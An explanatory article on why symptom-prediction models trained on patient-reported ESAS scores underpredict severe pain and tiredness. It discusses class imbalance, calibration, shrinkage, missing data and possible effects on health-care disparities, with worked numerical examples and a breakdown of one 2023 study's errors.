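# Class Imbalance in Clinical Symptom Prediction and Health-Care Disparities

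## What is symptom prediction, and what does class imbalance mean?

Symptom prediction uses statistical models to estimate how severe a patient's symptoms will be at a later date, based on what the clinic already knows about the patient. In cancer care, the models usually learn from questionnaires on which patients have scored their own pain, tiredness or nausea. Most of those scores are low, and few are severe. Class imbalance means that some of the possible outcomes, called classes, are much rarer in the data than others. A model trained on imbalanced data tends not to predict the rare classes often enough.

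Bhati, Jones and Durand (2023), in *Interpret Your Care*, trained such a model on the records of 20,163 cancer patients. They argued that the class imbalance in their data could make treatment unequal and worsen health-care disparities, which are avoidable differences in care or its results between social groups, such as racial groups, income groups, or men and women. Their argument takes several steps to get from a statistical property of a dataset to a claim about justice in hospitals.

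### Why clinics ask patients to score their symptoms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a patient-reported outcome as a health measure, such as a pain score from 0 to 10, that comes directly from the patient without interpretation by a physician or anyone else. Clinics collect these scores because staff miss many symptoms. Clinicians fail to detect symptoms up to half the time in patients receiving treatment for advanced cancer (Basch, Deal and colleagues, 2017, *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*). They also tend to record lower severity than patients do (Paudel, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Longitudinal Patterns of Symptoms in Patients Undergoing Chemotherapy*).

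Regular symptom reporting seems to help patients in some ways but not others. *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (Basch, Schrag and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRO-TECT trial, in which 52 US oncology practices either gave usual care or invited patients with metastatic cancer to fill in a weekly symptom survey. Severe or worsening symptoms triggered an alert. Patients in the monitored practices went longer before a first emergency visit but did not live longer, according to HealthDay's *Patient-Reported Symptom Monitoring Aids Cancer Treatment Outcomes* (2025).

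A German trial of 909 women with metastatic breast cancer tested a similar scheme, in which an alert prompted a telephone call from a nurse or physician. In *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Karsten, Gebert and colleagues (2026) found that fatigue was 5.4 points lower in the monitored group after six months. A difference of 3.3 points is considered large enough to matter to patients. The women knew which group they were in before they gave their first scores, and the monitored group reported less fatigue from the start. The analysis adjusted for this initial difference, but some of the benefit may still reflect how knowing their group affected the women's answers.

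Collecting symptom scores does not ensure that clinicians act on them. Ontario's cancer clinics have routinely collected these scores since 2007, yet more than ten years later few clinicians there reported looking at them, and few patients with high scores received a targeted treatment, according to *Patient-reported symptom and urgent healthcare use in neuroendocrine tumors* (Hallet, Noel and colleagues, 2026).

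### Why predict a score that the patient could simply give

Bhati and colleagues offer two reasons: frequent surveys burden patients, and a forecast of high symptoms would let clinicians act before they arrive.

The burden on patients depends on the questionnaire. The German patients were asked 51 to 57 questions every week. The questionnaire in the 2023 dataset is far shorter and takes a minute or less to complete, according to the review *Person‐Centered Care Planning*. Even so, people stop answering. The US patients whom Paudel and colleagues followed received a prompt twice a week for up to six months, and the median patient completed four questionnaires. The number of patients who answered fell from 1,886 in week 1 to 275 in week 26, partly because the prompts stopped when chemotherapy ended. A model could estimate the missing answers, but it also has to learn from records in which many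 answers are missing.

Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* that guidelines mostly tell clinicians to treat symptoms after they appear. Nausea is the exception, because doctors prescribe preventive drugs based on the known risk of each chemotherapy regimen. Predicting other symptoms, such as pain and tiredness, would let doctors treat those early too. Yuan and colleagues therefore built models to predict whether a symptom score would rise by three or more points within 30 days of a treatment, while Bhati and colleagues predicted the score itself at the patient's next survey.

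### The questionnaire and its bands

Both teams used the Edmonton Symptom Assessment System (ESAS), which Bruera and colleagues published in 1991 for palliative care patients. Patients originally marked a point on a 100-millimetre line. They now choose a whole number from 0 (no symptom) to 10 (the worst possible) for each of nine items: pain, tiredness, drowsiness, nausea, lack of appetite, shortness of breath, depression, anxiety and overall wellbeing. In the manual for the revised version, *Edmonton Symptom Assessment System* (2018), Nekolaichuk, Beaumont and colleagues instruct patients to rate how they feel now, and describe the form as only one part of a clinical assessment.

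Researchers usually sort the scores into four bands:

| Score | Band |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 to 3 | mild |
| 4 to 6 | moderate |
| 7 to 10 | severe |

The bands are a convention, and their boundaries vary. Hallet and colleagues count 0 as mild. The severe band is still clinically meaningful. In their study of 4,278 Ontario patients with neuroendocrine tumours, patients whose highest score was severe had about three times the odds of an emergency visit or unplanned hospital stay in the next 14 days as patients whose scores were all 3 or below.

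The recorded scores contain mistakes. In a survey of 48 palliative-care staff, only 14 agreed that patients find ESAS easy to understand. Patients confused tiredness with drowsiness, and some read the appetite scale backwards. The revised ESAS added short definitions and renamed "appetite" as "lack of appetite". A model's prediction can therefore differ from the recorded score partly because the recorded score is wrong.

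### How rare severe scores are

Bhati and colleagues treated each of the eleven possible scores as a class. If the answers were spread evenly, each class would hold about 9% of them, but about 44% of pain scores and 22% of tiredness scores were 0, and the higher levels were rarer. Other studies found a similar pattern. Richardson and Jones (2009), in *A review of the reliability and validity of the Edmonton Symptom Assessment*, examined 39 papers on ESAS and described a floor effect, meaning that answers pile up at the bottom of the scale. Paudel and colleagues analysed 35,059 US questionnaires from a different instrument with only four levels, and 43% of the answers were no pain and 7% were severe pain.

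The degree of imbalance depends on whether one counts patients or visits. Philp, Bouchard-Fortier and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Reported Symptom Burden and Temporal Trends During the First 18 Months*, studied 35,559 Ontario women with gynaecological cancers and found that 33.5% reported severe tiredness at least once in 18 months, and 9.3% reported severe nausea. These percentages count patients, and they are smaller for a model that makes a new prediction at every visit. In the data of Yuan and colleagues, a rise of three or more points followed only 8% to 14% of treatments, depending on the symptom, although 25% to 40% of patients had such a rise at some point. The imbalance also changed over time in the US data, where severe reports fell from 5% of all symptom scores in the first week of chemotherapy to 1% in week 26.

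### Measuring a model on rare outcomes

In a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 patients, 50 will report severe pain at their next visit. The base rate, the share of patients with the outcome, is 5%. A model sorts the patients into three levels of predicted risk.

| Predicted risk of severe pain | Patients | Turn out severe | Turn out not severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 12% | 100 | 12 | 88 |
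| 1% | 800 | 8 | 792 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The clinic flags patients for attention when their predicted risk is above a chosen **threshold**. With a threshold of 20%, it flags the 100 patients in the top row. **Sensitivity** is the share of severe cases that the model flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are truly severe, here 30 of 100, or 30%. Lowering the threshold to 10% adds the 100 patients in the second row. Sensitivity rises to 84% (42 of 50), positive predictive value drops to 21% (42 of 200), and the nurses have twice as many calls to make.

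Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 950 of the 1,000 patients and would miss every severe case.

**Calibration** is agreement between predicted and observed risk. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients given a 30% risk turn out severe, and the other rows also match. **AUROC** is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Pairing each of the 50 severe patients with each of the 950 others makes 47,500 pairs. The severe patient has the higher predicted risk in 35,904 of them, and the two tie in 9,492. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

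A model's calibration can change while its AUROC stays the same. If the model halved every predicted risk, to 15%, 6% and 0.5%, the order of the patients and the AUROC would not change, but the clinic's 20% threshold would no longer flag anyone. This case is important for a study of underprediction because readers could not detect it in a paper that reports only AUROC.

Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were severe, as in the last week of the US data, and the model caught the same share of them and raised false alarms at the same rate, it would flag 6 severe patients and about 73 others. Positive predictive value would fall from 30% to 8%.

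Real models perform worse than this invented one. Yuan and colleagues' models had an average AUROC of 0.71 across the nine ESAS symptoms. For nausea, they set the threshold at 22.9%, which produced an alarm before one treatment in ten. Of those alarms, 28.5% were correct, compared with a base rate of 9.2%. Although the models were reasonably well calibrated, the alarms caught only 34.5% of the deteriorations in nausea.

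### Rare scores and missing people

Class imbalance means that some outcomes are rarer than others, as when fewer patients have severe pain than no pain. It would appear even in a dataset that represented every social group perfectly. Group under-representation is a different problem, in which the data include too few patients from a social group, and it could occur even if every pain level had the same number of patients.

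The US questionnaires show both. Patients reported severe pain on 7% of them, and of the 3,725 patients, 87% were White and 56 (under 2%) were Hispanic. If each of those 56 sent in one questionnaire and reported severe pain at the average rate, a model would have about four examples to learn what precedes severe pain in Hispanic patients. Adding more severe reports from White patients would reduce the class imbalance but wouldn't add any examples from Hispanic patients.

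In practice the two problems can make each other worse. Philp and colleagues found that 40% of Ontario women with gynaecological cancers never completed an ESAS form in the 18 months after diagnosis, and that they tended to be older, sicker and more marginalised. Among the women who did complete one, those in the least deprived fifth of areas had 41% lower odds of a severe pain score than those in the most deprived fifth. The women who never completed a form therefore probably include more than their share of severe cases.

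A prediction error is the difference between the symptom score a model predicts for a patient at one visit and the score the patient reports. It harms nobody if no one uses the prediction. A health-care disparity is a difference between groups in care or its results, and it can exist where no model is in use. If a model missed severe pain equally often in rich and poor patients, it would be a bad model, but its errors alone would not show a disparity.

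### The argument in four links

Bhati and colleagues argue that skewed data can make predictions unfair, that this leads to inequity in treatment, and that it "may exacerbate health care disparities". The argument has four steps.

1. **Models underpredict severe levels.** Because severe scores are rare in the training data, the model gives patients who will have severe symptoms too low a score or too low a risk.
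2. **The errors reach care.** Someone acts on the low prediction, or fails to act because of it, and the patient gets later or weaker treatment than a better forecast would have brought.
3. **The errors fall more on disadvantaged groups.** Either the model misses a larger share of their severe cases, or they have more severe cases to miss.
4. **The gap in care or outcomes widens.** The difference between groups ends up larger than it would have been without the model.

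The 2023 study tested only the first link, and it found the largest errors at the top of the pain scale. For the last step, it cites a 2018 paper by Rajkomar and colleagues on fairness in medical machine learning. The study's records listed sex, age and cancer type but not race or income, and it did not compare errors between men and women or between age groups. Its phrase "groups of patients", used in discussing equal performance, refers to patients grouped by symptom level. A model can be unfair in that sense if it serves people in severe pain worse than people in none, even when no social group fares worse than another.

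The fourth link also requires comparing the model with clinicians working without one, who already miss many symptoms and may miss more in some groups than in others. A model that performs unevenly across groups could still narrow the gap if it replaced clinical judgement that was more uneven.

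## Why do models predict severe symptoms too rarely?

The standard explanation is that severe symptoms are rare in the training data. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Oversampling-enhanced Multi-class Imbalanced Classification Framework for Patient Health Status Prediction*, used questionnaires from radiotherapy patients to predict outcomes such as pain and poor sleep. They write that many standard learning algorithms try to maximise overall accuracy, which leads them to favour common classes over rare ones. Rarity does cause some of the underprediction, but weak predictors, small samples and missing questionnaires can cause it too, and lowering a threshold or collecting more data will not fix all of these problems.

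### The base rate and the cut-off

Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients will report severe pain at their next visit, and a warning sign, such as a recent jump in the pain score, is eight times as common among them as among the other patients. Before anyone checks for the sign, a patient's odds of severe pain are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. Finding the sign multiplies the odds by eight, to about 0.42, which is a risk of 0.42/1.42, or about 30%.

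If 5% of a clinic's patients have severe pain, and a sign is eight times as common in them as in other patients, a patient with the sign has about a 30% risk of severe pain. That is six times the base rate, but a model with a 50% cut-off still classes the patient as not severe. If half of the clinic's patients had severe pain, the same sign would mean a risk of 89%. At a base rate of 5%, a sign must be more than 19 times as common in patients with severe pain as in others to raise the risk above 50%.

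Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with a certain sign have severe pain, and a model correctly gives each of them a 30% risk. The underprediction appears when software turns that risk into a yes or a no. With a 50% cut-off, it labels all 100 patients "not severe" and misses the 30 severe cases. This makes fewer mistakes than labelling them all "severe", but a 50% cut-off makes sense only if missing a severe case is exactly as bad as raising a false alarm. In general, flagging a patient is worthwhile when the risk times the harm of a miss is greater than the probability that the pain is not severe times the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off should be 10%, and these patients should be flagged.

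Some researchers leave the cut-off at 50% anyway, and van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. In simulations where 1% of patients had the outcome and the predictors gave an AUROC of about 0.75, the typical model had a sensitivity of 0% at a 50% cut-off. They also used real data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 20% of which were malignant. The model caught 31% of the malignant tumours at the 50% cut-off and roughly 70% when the cut-off was 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. The lower cut-off also reduced the share of benign tumours classed correctly from 96% to about 75%. Resampling the training data had a similar effect on both figures, but it also made the predicted risks much too high.

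### Three training goals, three predictions

A model that predicts a score from 0 to 10 has to return one number even when many scores are possible. The best number depends on how the designers count errors. Take a hypothetical patient with these chances of reporting each pain score at the next visit:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
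| Chance | 28% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The chance of a severe score, 7 or more, is 30%. Four possible predictions for this patient perform as follows:

| Predicted score | Chance of being exactly right | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **28%** | 3.84 | 26.2 |
| 3 | 7% | **3.00** | 12.1 |
| 3.84 | 0% | 3.02 | **11.4** |
| 8 | 10% | 4.46 | 28.7 |

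For a patient with a 30% chance of severe pain, three different training goals all lead to a prediction below the severe band. A model trained for accuracy predicts 0, the most common level. A model trained to minimise absolute error, the distance between prediction and truth, predicts the median, which is 3. A model trained to minimise squared error, which counts a miss of four points as 16 times as bad as a miss of one point, predicts the mean, 3.84. Predicting 8 gives a larger expected error than predicting 3 on both absolute and squared error, because 8 is far off in the more likely case that the pain turns out mild.

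Accuracy is a poor goal for symptom scores because it treats a prediction of 0 for a patient who reports 10 as no worse than a prediction of 9. Gneiting (2017), in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?*, proved that choosing the most probable category is best only when all mistakes count equally in this way.

Splitting the scale into eleven classes, as Bhati and colleagues did, makes the problem worse. A second patient might have a 13% chance of each score from 7 to 10, a 20% chance of a 0, and a 28% chance spread over the scores from 1 to 6. Severe pain is more likely than not, at 52%, but the most probable score is 0. The median is 7 and the mean is 5.4.

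Absolute error can also be misleading when most outcomes are low, because a model can score well by always predicting a low value. In a simulation in Gneiting (2009), *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, one forecaster knew the true process behind a volatile asset price and predicted its mean every day, while another always predicted 0.05. The constant forecast had a slightly smaller average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a much larger average squared error (7.61 against 5.07). In the pain data of Bhati and colleagues, a rule that predicted no pain for everyone was likewise wrong by only 1.65 points on average.

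Yan and colleagues' explanation describes the step from probabilities to a single label better than it describes training. Logistic regression, for example, is fitted by finding the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable, not those that maximise accuracy. With enough data and a suitable model, it would give the patient with the warning sign a 30% risk of severe pain. That information is lost only when someone reduces the probabilities to one predicted level.

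### Why a calibrated model gives severe patients low scores

Changing the cut-off or the training goal cannot supply information that the predictors lack. The effect of weak predictors has an exact form for models that minimise squared error. It depends on R squared, the share of the variation in true scores that the predictions account for, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for useless ones. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, show for linear regression that

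average prediction = mean score + R squared × (true score − mean score).

If the mean pain score is 2 and R squared is 0.4, patients who truly score 9 get an average prediction of 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.8, and patients who truly score 0 get 1.2. The model therefore underpredicts high scores and overpredicts low ones.

The same model can be calibrated despite this shrinkage, in the sense that patients with a prediction of 4.8 have an average true score of 4.8. Calibration is assessed among patients who received the same prediction, while shrinkage is assessed among patients who had the same true score. The patients with a prediction of 4.8 include some who will score 9 and many who will score 2 or 3, and the model cannot distinguish between them.

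The errors of the best squared-error prediction are uncorrelated with the prediction itself, because otherwise the model could use the correlation to improve. The covariance of predictions and true scores therefore equals the variance of the predictions. Dividing this covariance by the variance of the true scores gives the slope of the predictions on the true scores, which is R squared. Dividing it by the variance of the predictions gives the slope of the true scores on the predictions, which is 1, as calibration requires.

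The same pattern appears with risks instead of scores for the perfectly calibrated model in the hypothetical clinic of 1,000 patients. The predicted risk averaged only 21% for the 50 severe patients, compared with 4% for the other 950. The difference, 17 percentage points, is the model's R squared.

The 4.8 figure is exact only if the average prediction rises linearly with the true score. ESAS scores cluster at 0, so the real relationship is probably curved, although the best-fitting straight line still has a slope of R squared.

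Self-reported symptoms can be hard to predict. *Mapping PTSD symptoms to brain networks* describes a model that predicted patients' questionnaire scores for post-traumatic stress disorder with an R squared of 0.29. For two of the four groups of symptoms, R squared was 0.06 or lower. If a model predicted pain scores with a mean of 2, patients with a true score of 9 would get 8.3 on average with an R squared of 0.9, 4.0 with 0.29, and 2.4 with 0.06.

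Average error can hide a narrow range of predictions. *Learning from data to predict future symptoms of oncology patients* compared two methods of predicting sleep disturbance, anxiety and depression in the week after chemotherapy. The two methods had fairly similar results, but one method's predictions varied less from patient to patient.

Rarity contributes to the shrinkage because, when most scores are low, the mean is near the bottom of the scale, far from the scores of severe patients. With a mean of 2 and an R squared of 0.4, the model predicts 4.8 for a true score of 9, which is 4.2 points too low. If severe pain were common and the mean were 5, the same R squared would give a prediction of 6.6, which is 2.4 points too low.

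Lee and Chen offer a regression method that forces the slope to 1. In the example, it would raise a prediction of 4.8 to 9. That would be right for the patients who score 9 but badly wrong for the others with the same predictors, whose scores bring the average down to 4.8. *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction* (2024) reports that corrections of this type generally raise the mean squared error.

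Measurement errors in the predictors flatten the predictions further. An astronomy paper, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), derives this effect for a straight line fitted to noisy measurements. Noise in the predictor multiplies the slope by a factor below 1, which shrinks as the noise grows relative to the spread of the true values. If noise makes up a quarter of the variance in the recorded predictor, the factor is 0.75. Collecting more data of the same quality does not correct the slope. Noise in the outcome makes the estimated slope less precise but does not flatten it.

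Mistakes in recorded scores can lead models to underpredict severe symptoms. The previous symptom score was a leading predictor for Bhati and colleagues, but patients sometimes misread the ESAS form. A patient who felt a 4 might have recorded a 9 by mistake, so a model can be more accurate overall if it predicts a score below 9 the next time. That prediction is too low for patients whose 9 was correct.

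### Too few severe cases to learn from

All of the effects so far would appear even with unlimited data. Real datasets also have few severe cases, which makes estimates imprecise. Suppose 20 of the 400 patients in a study had severe pain, and 12 of those 20 showed the warning sign. The estimated share is 60%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 82%. If the sign occurs in 7.5% of the other patients, it could be 5 to 11 times as common in severe patients, and the risk of severe pain for a patient with the sign could be 21% to 36%. With 2,000 severe patients, the margin of error on the 60% would be about two points either way.

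Instability alone can make estimates too high or too low, but *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives a reason they tend to be too low. Its example is war, which is much rarer than severe pain. When a predictor tends to be higher in the rare cases, the lowest value in a small sample of those cases will usually be higher than the lowest value among all such cases in the population. The sample therefore contains too little evidence that the outcome also occurs at lower values, while the many ordinary cases show more accurately how high the predictor can go without the outcome. As a result, the model places the boundary between the two groups too high.

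For a simple logistic regression, in which only the constant term is unknown, they derived the approximate bias in that constant:

bias ≈ (p − 0.5) / (n × p × (1 − p)),

where n is the number of observations and p is the share with the outcome. The bias is negative whenever the outcome is rarer than 50%. With 100 patients and 5% severe, it is −0.095, which makes the odds 9% too low and turns a true risk of 5% into 4.6%. With 1,000 patients the odds are 1% too low. Bhati and colleagues trained on 90,046 surveys, and if 5% of these were severe, the odds would be about 0.01% too low.

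The bias is larger when the model also has to estimate a predictor's effect. King and Zeng simulated data with one predictor and events in 1.1% of observations. Across a wide range of patients, the ordinary risk estimates differed from corrected ones by up to about 4 percentage points with 500 observations and 2 points with 2,000, but the typical gap was smaller.

The number of events matters much more here than their percentage. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison (2012) compares three datasets in which 2% of cases have the outcome. Having 20 events among 1,000 cases is a problem, 200 among 10,000 may be fine, and 2,000 among 100,000 is not a concern.

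The simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues also suggest that this bias explains little of the underprediction in clinical models. Some of their training sets had only about 25 events among 2,500 patients, yet models trained on the unaltered data still predicted risks that were correct on average. In its own training data, ordinary logistic regression with a constant term always predicts risks that add up to the number of events, so if it gives some patients too low a risk, it must give others too high a risk.

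Safeguards against unstable estimates can pull the predictions for severe patients down by more than the bias does. Two are common:

- **Minimum leaf sizes.** A decision tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves, and gives each member of a leaf the same prediction. Designers set a minimum leaf size so that the tree does not react to flukes. Suppose the minimum is 50, and 10 patients share a rare combination of drug and tumour that leads to severe pain in 9 of them. The tree has to put them in a leaf with at least 40 other patients. If 5% of those have severe pain, the leaf has 11 severe cases among 50, and all of its members get a risk of 22%. The 10 patients should have had 90%.
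- **Regularisation.** This is a penalty on large coefficients, which keeps a model from relying too heavily on any one predictor. A sign that multiplies the odds by 8 has a coefficient of 2.08 on the logarithmic scale that logistic regression uses. If the penalty halves the coefficient, the sign multiplies the odds by only 2.8, and at a base rate of 5% the patient's risk drops from 30% to 13%. The penalty has the most effect when there are few severe cases, because a few cases provide little evidence to set against it.

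Both safeguards are sensible, because a tree with tiny leaves would find many combinations that predict severe pain only by chance. But they also make the model miss unusual combinations that do lead to severe pain before it misses more common ones.

Models with many predictors can overfit, matching the training data closely but doing worse on new patients. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains why the rare class suffers more. When there are enough predictors to separate the two classes perfectly in the training data, the model does so partly by exploiting coincidences. It can easily fit the few rare cases this way, so it moves the boundary between the classes close to them. New rare cases do not share these coincidences, so many of them fall on the wrong side. In a simulation with 100 training cases and 200 predictors, the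 error on the rare class rose toward 100% as that class became rarer, while the error on the common class fell toward zero. This is a risk for models that use genetic data or the text of clinical notes, but it is unlikely to explain why a model like that of Bhati and colleagues, which had at most seven predictors, would predict severe symptoms too rarely.

### Severe scores that never reach the data

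A model can also learn the wrong base rate because the patients who feel worst are less likely to answer. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 patients are in severe pain, but half of them and a fifth of the others skip the questionnaire. The records then contain 25 severe scores among 785, and the base rate appears to be 3.2% instead of 5%. If the warning sign itself doesn't affect who skips, the model gives a patient with the sign a 21% risk of severe pain instead of the true 30%.

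The error is larger if the database treats missing scores as normal. If a random half of the severe cases are recorded as not severe, every predicted risk is half of what it should be, so the patient with the sign gets 15% instead of 30%.

These errors differ from the earlier ones because the predicted risks themselves are wrong. Testing the model on other records from the same clinic will not reveal them, because those records have the same gaps and the model will look well calibrated. Only outside information, such as telephone calls to the patients who did not answer, would show the errors.

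Studies of cancer patients often find that the sicker ones drop out. *Health-Related Quality of Life in SCALOP* covers a British trial of pancreatic cancer treatments in which over 90% of patients in each group returned the first questionnaire. By week 39, the return rate was 71% in one group and 66% in the other, and very few patients answered after their cancer had progressed. *A longitudinal analysis of patient satisfaction with care and quality of life*, a study of cancer outpatients, lost 19% of its participants before the last survey. Those who left had reported a lower quality of life at the start than those who stayed, and more of them had lung or head and neck cancer.

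Missing data can also lead models to predict severe symptoms too often. In *The association of diabetes mellitus and routinely collected patient‐reported outcomes*, 18% of the cancer patients never answered any questionnaire. These patients were more likely to have stage I cancer, the earliest stage, and less likely to have had chemotherapy. Clinics may ask their sickest patients to fill out questionnaires more often. Such records would contain too many severe scores, so a model trained on them could overestimate the risk for the average patient.

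The effect of missing scores depends largely on whether the model has information about why they are missing. If older patients skip more questionnaires, but skipping is unrelated to pain among patients of the same age, a model that includes age can still estimate risk correctly. If patients skip because of the pain they feel that day, no recorded variable can fully make up for the missing scores. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, and the outpatient study concluded that its data were of this type.

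Model builders often exclude patients or records with missing data. *Artificial neural networks for simultaneously predicting the risk of multiple co‐occurring symptoms* used ESAS scores from Ontario and left out patients who had not been screened for symptoms. Yan and colleagues removed rows with missing values. If some social groups skip screening or questions more often than others, the models' errors will also be uneven between groups.

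### Rarity or weak information?

Varying rarity and predictor strength one at a time separates their effects. A formula in King and Zeng makes this possible for a single predictor that follows a bell curve with the same spread in severe patients and in other patients. The predictor's strength is the distance between the two group averages, in standard deviations. The table gives the sensitivity of a model with a 50% cut-off and enough data to estimate everything exactly.

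| Distance between groups | AUROC | Sensitivity, 50% severe | Sensitivity, 5% severe | Sensitivity, 1% severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 69% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% | 32% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 93% | 70% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 98% | 90% | 80% |

When the base rate drops from 50% to 5%, the weakest predictor's sensitivity falls almost to zero, while the strongest predictor's falls by eight percentage points. Symptom models are about as weak as the weakest predictor in the table, or weaker, since Yuan and colleagues' models had an average AUROC of 0.71.

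Lowering the cut-off restores the lost sensitivity but causes more false alarms. If the clinic flags everyone whose risk is above the base rate, the weakest predictor has a sensitivity of 69% at any base rate. At a base rate of 5%, however, only 11% of the patients it flags are truly severe, compared with 69% for the strongest predictor. If half of all patients were severe, the weakest predictor would also reach 69%. Rarity therefore reduces the share of flagged patients who are truly severe much more for a weak predictor than for a strong one.

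Lyu and colleagues reached a similar result for models with many predictors. When the signal is strong enough, the model makes almost no errors on either class, however the designers treat the imbalance. When the signal is moderate, the model misses nearly all the rare cases unless someone moves the decision boundary, which is enough to fix the problem. When the signal is weak, no boundary does better than guessing.

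In experiments, class imbalance has seldom been the main problem. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues write, "Outcome imbalance is not a problem in itself." *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011) varied class overlap and imbalance separately for one type of classifier, the support vector machine. It attributed poor results on imbalanced data to other factors, such as rare cases that fall into several small, scattered clusters. Small training sets did badly because they held too few rare cases to show what the class looks like. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (2025) cites a comparison by Dudjak and colleagues in which noise in the data did the most harm, followed by class overlap and then imbalance.

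For the 2023 study, this suggests that a larger dataset of the same type would probably not help much. If only 5% of its training surveys recorded severe pain, the model still had about 4,500 severe examples. But its inputs for each patient were limited to sex, age, cancer type, two dates and the previous scores for pain and tiredness. They did not include pain medication, the spread of the tumour or the current treatment, any of which might distinguish a patient who is about to report a 9 from the many similar patients who will report a 2.

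## How far off are models built on patients' own reports?

If severe scores are rare and the predictors are weak, a model's forecasts should be too low for the patients in the most pain. Bhati and colleagues report their model's error separately for each of the eleven pain scores, which makes it possible to check this.

### How the 2023 study built its model

The 20,163 patients had breast, colorectal, or head and neck cancer, or lymphoma, and filled in about six surveys each between 2013 and 2019. Bhati and colleagues trained the model on the 90,046 surveys from before 4 October 2017 and tested it on the roughly 30,000 later ones. Splitting by date meant that the model could not use a patient's later scores to predict earlier ones, which a clinic could not do either.

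The model, LightGBM, builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To offset the class imbalance, the team used SMOTE, which creates synthetic cases of the rare classes. For each survey with a rare score, SMOTE finds the five most similar surveys with the same score and creates new ones at points between it and them. The team used it to make all eleven scores as common as a score of 0. If 44% of the training surveys recorded no pain, the balanced training set had about 436,000 surveys, four out of five of them synthetic.

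The study compared the model with two simple rules. One predicts 0 for everyone, because 0 is the most common score. The other repeats the patient's last score, which could be anywhere from a day to more than five years old.

### Errors at each pain score

The table gives the average absolute error for patients at each true score. The last column shows a rule that predicts 10 for everyone. Bhati and colleagues did not test this rule, but its error is the difference between 10 and the true score.

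| True pain score | Model | Repeat the last score | Always predict 0 | Always predict 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | **0.52** | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.34 | **0.91** | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.89 | **1.30** | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.11 | **1.50** | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 2.30 | **1.82** | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.45 | **2.04** | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2.54 | **2.39** | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | **2.67** | 2.76 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | **2.65** | 2.89 | 8 | 2 |
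| 9 | **2.59** | 2.98 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | **4.41** | 5.03 | 10 | 0 |
| Plain average of the rows | 2.34 | 2.19 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Weighted error | 3.52 | 3.88 | 8.72 | 1.28 |

Bold marks the more accurate prediction, either the model's or the patient's last score. Repeating the last score was more accurate than the model for patients who reported 0 to 6 and less accurate for those who reported 7 or more.

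For patients who reported 10, the model was off by 4.41 points on average. Predictions cannot exceed 10, so all of these errors were underestimates, and the average prediction was about 5.6, in the moderate band. For patients who reported 0, the average prediction was 0.8. The average predictions for the two groups were therefore less than five points apart, although their reported scores differed by ten. Weak predictors cause this shrinkage, and it remained even though SMOTE had made all the scores equally common in the training data.

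The direction of the errors is less clear in the middle of the scale. For patients who reported 5, an average error of 2.45 could mean that the model predicted about 2.5, about 7.5, or a mixture of high and low scores. For patients who reported 9, the model could overestimate by only one point, so most of the error must have come from underestimates.

The errors stay between 2.4 and 2.7 from score 5 to score 9, although patients reported 9 much less often than 5, and then jump at 10, so rarity alone does not explain them. The gap between patients' previous and current scores shows a similar jump. Patients who reported 10 had given an average of only about 5 on their previous survey, so the model's strongest predictor pointed to moderate pain. A few of the 10s may also have been mistakes on the form, which no model could predict.

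Tiredness was easier to predict than pain. The better of the two tiredness models was off by 2.52 points for patients who reported 10, so its average prediction for them was about 7.5. Bhati and colleagues attribute the smaller errors to a less severe class imbalance. But tiredness also seems more persistent than pain, since patients who reported 10 for tiredness had given an average of 6.75 in their previous report. The study cannot separate these two explanations.

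### The weighted error

Bhati and colleagues wanted a measure that would expose the rule that always predicts 0, whose average error over all patients is only 1.65 points. They calculated a weighted error in three steps:

1. For each score c, take the average absolute error among the patients who reported c. Call this MAE(c).
2. Give each score a weight, w(c) = (number of surveys with the most common score) / (number of surveys with score c).
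3. Weighted error = sum of w(c) × MAE(c), divided by the sum of w(c).

Suppose 10,000 patients reported a score of 0 and 100 reported a score of 10. The weight is 1 for score 0 and 100 for score 10. Averaging within each score already makes each patient at 10 count 100 times as much as a patient at 0, so with the weights added, a one-point error for a patient at 10 counts 10,000 times as much as the same error for a patient at 0.

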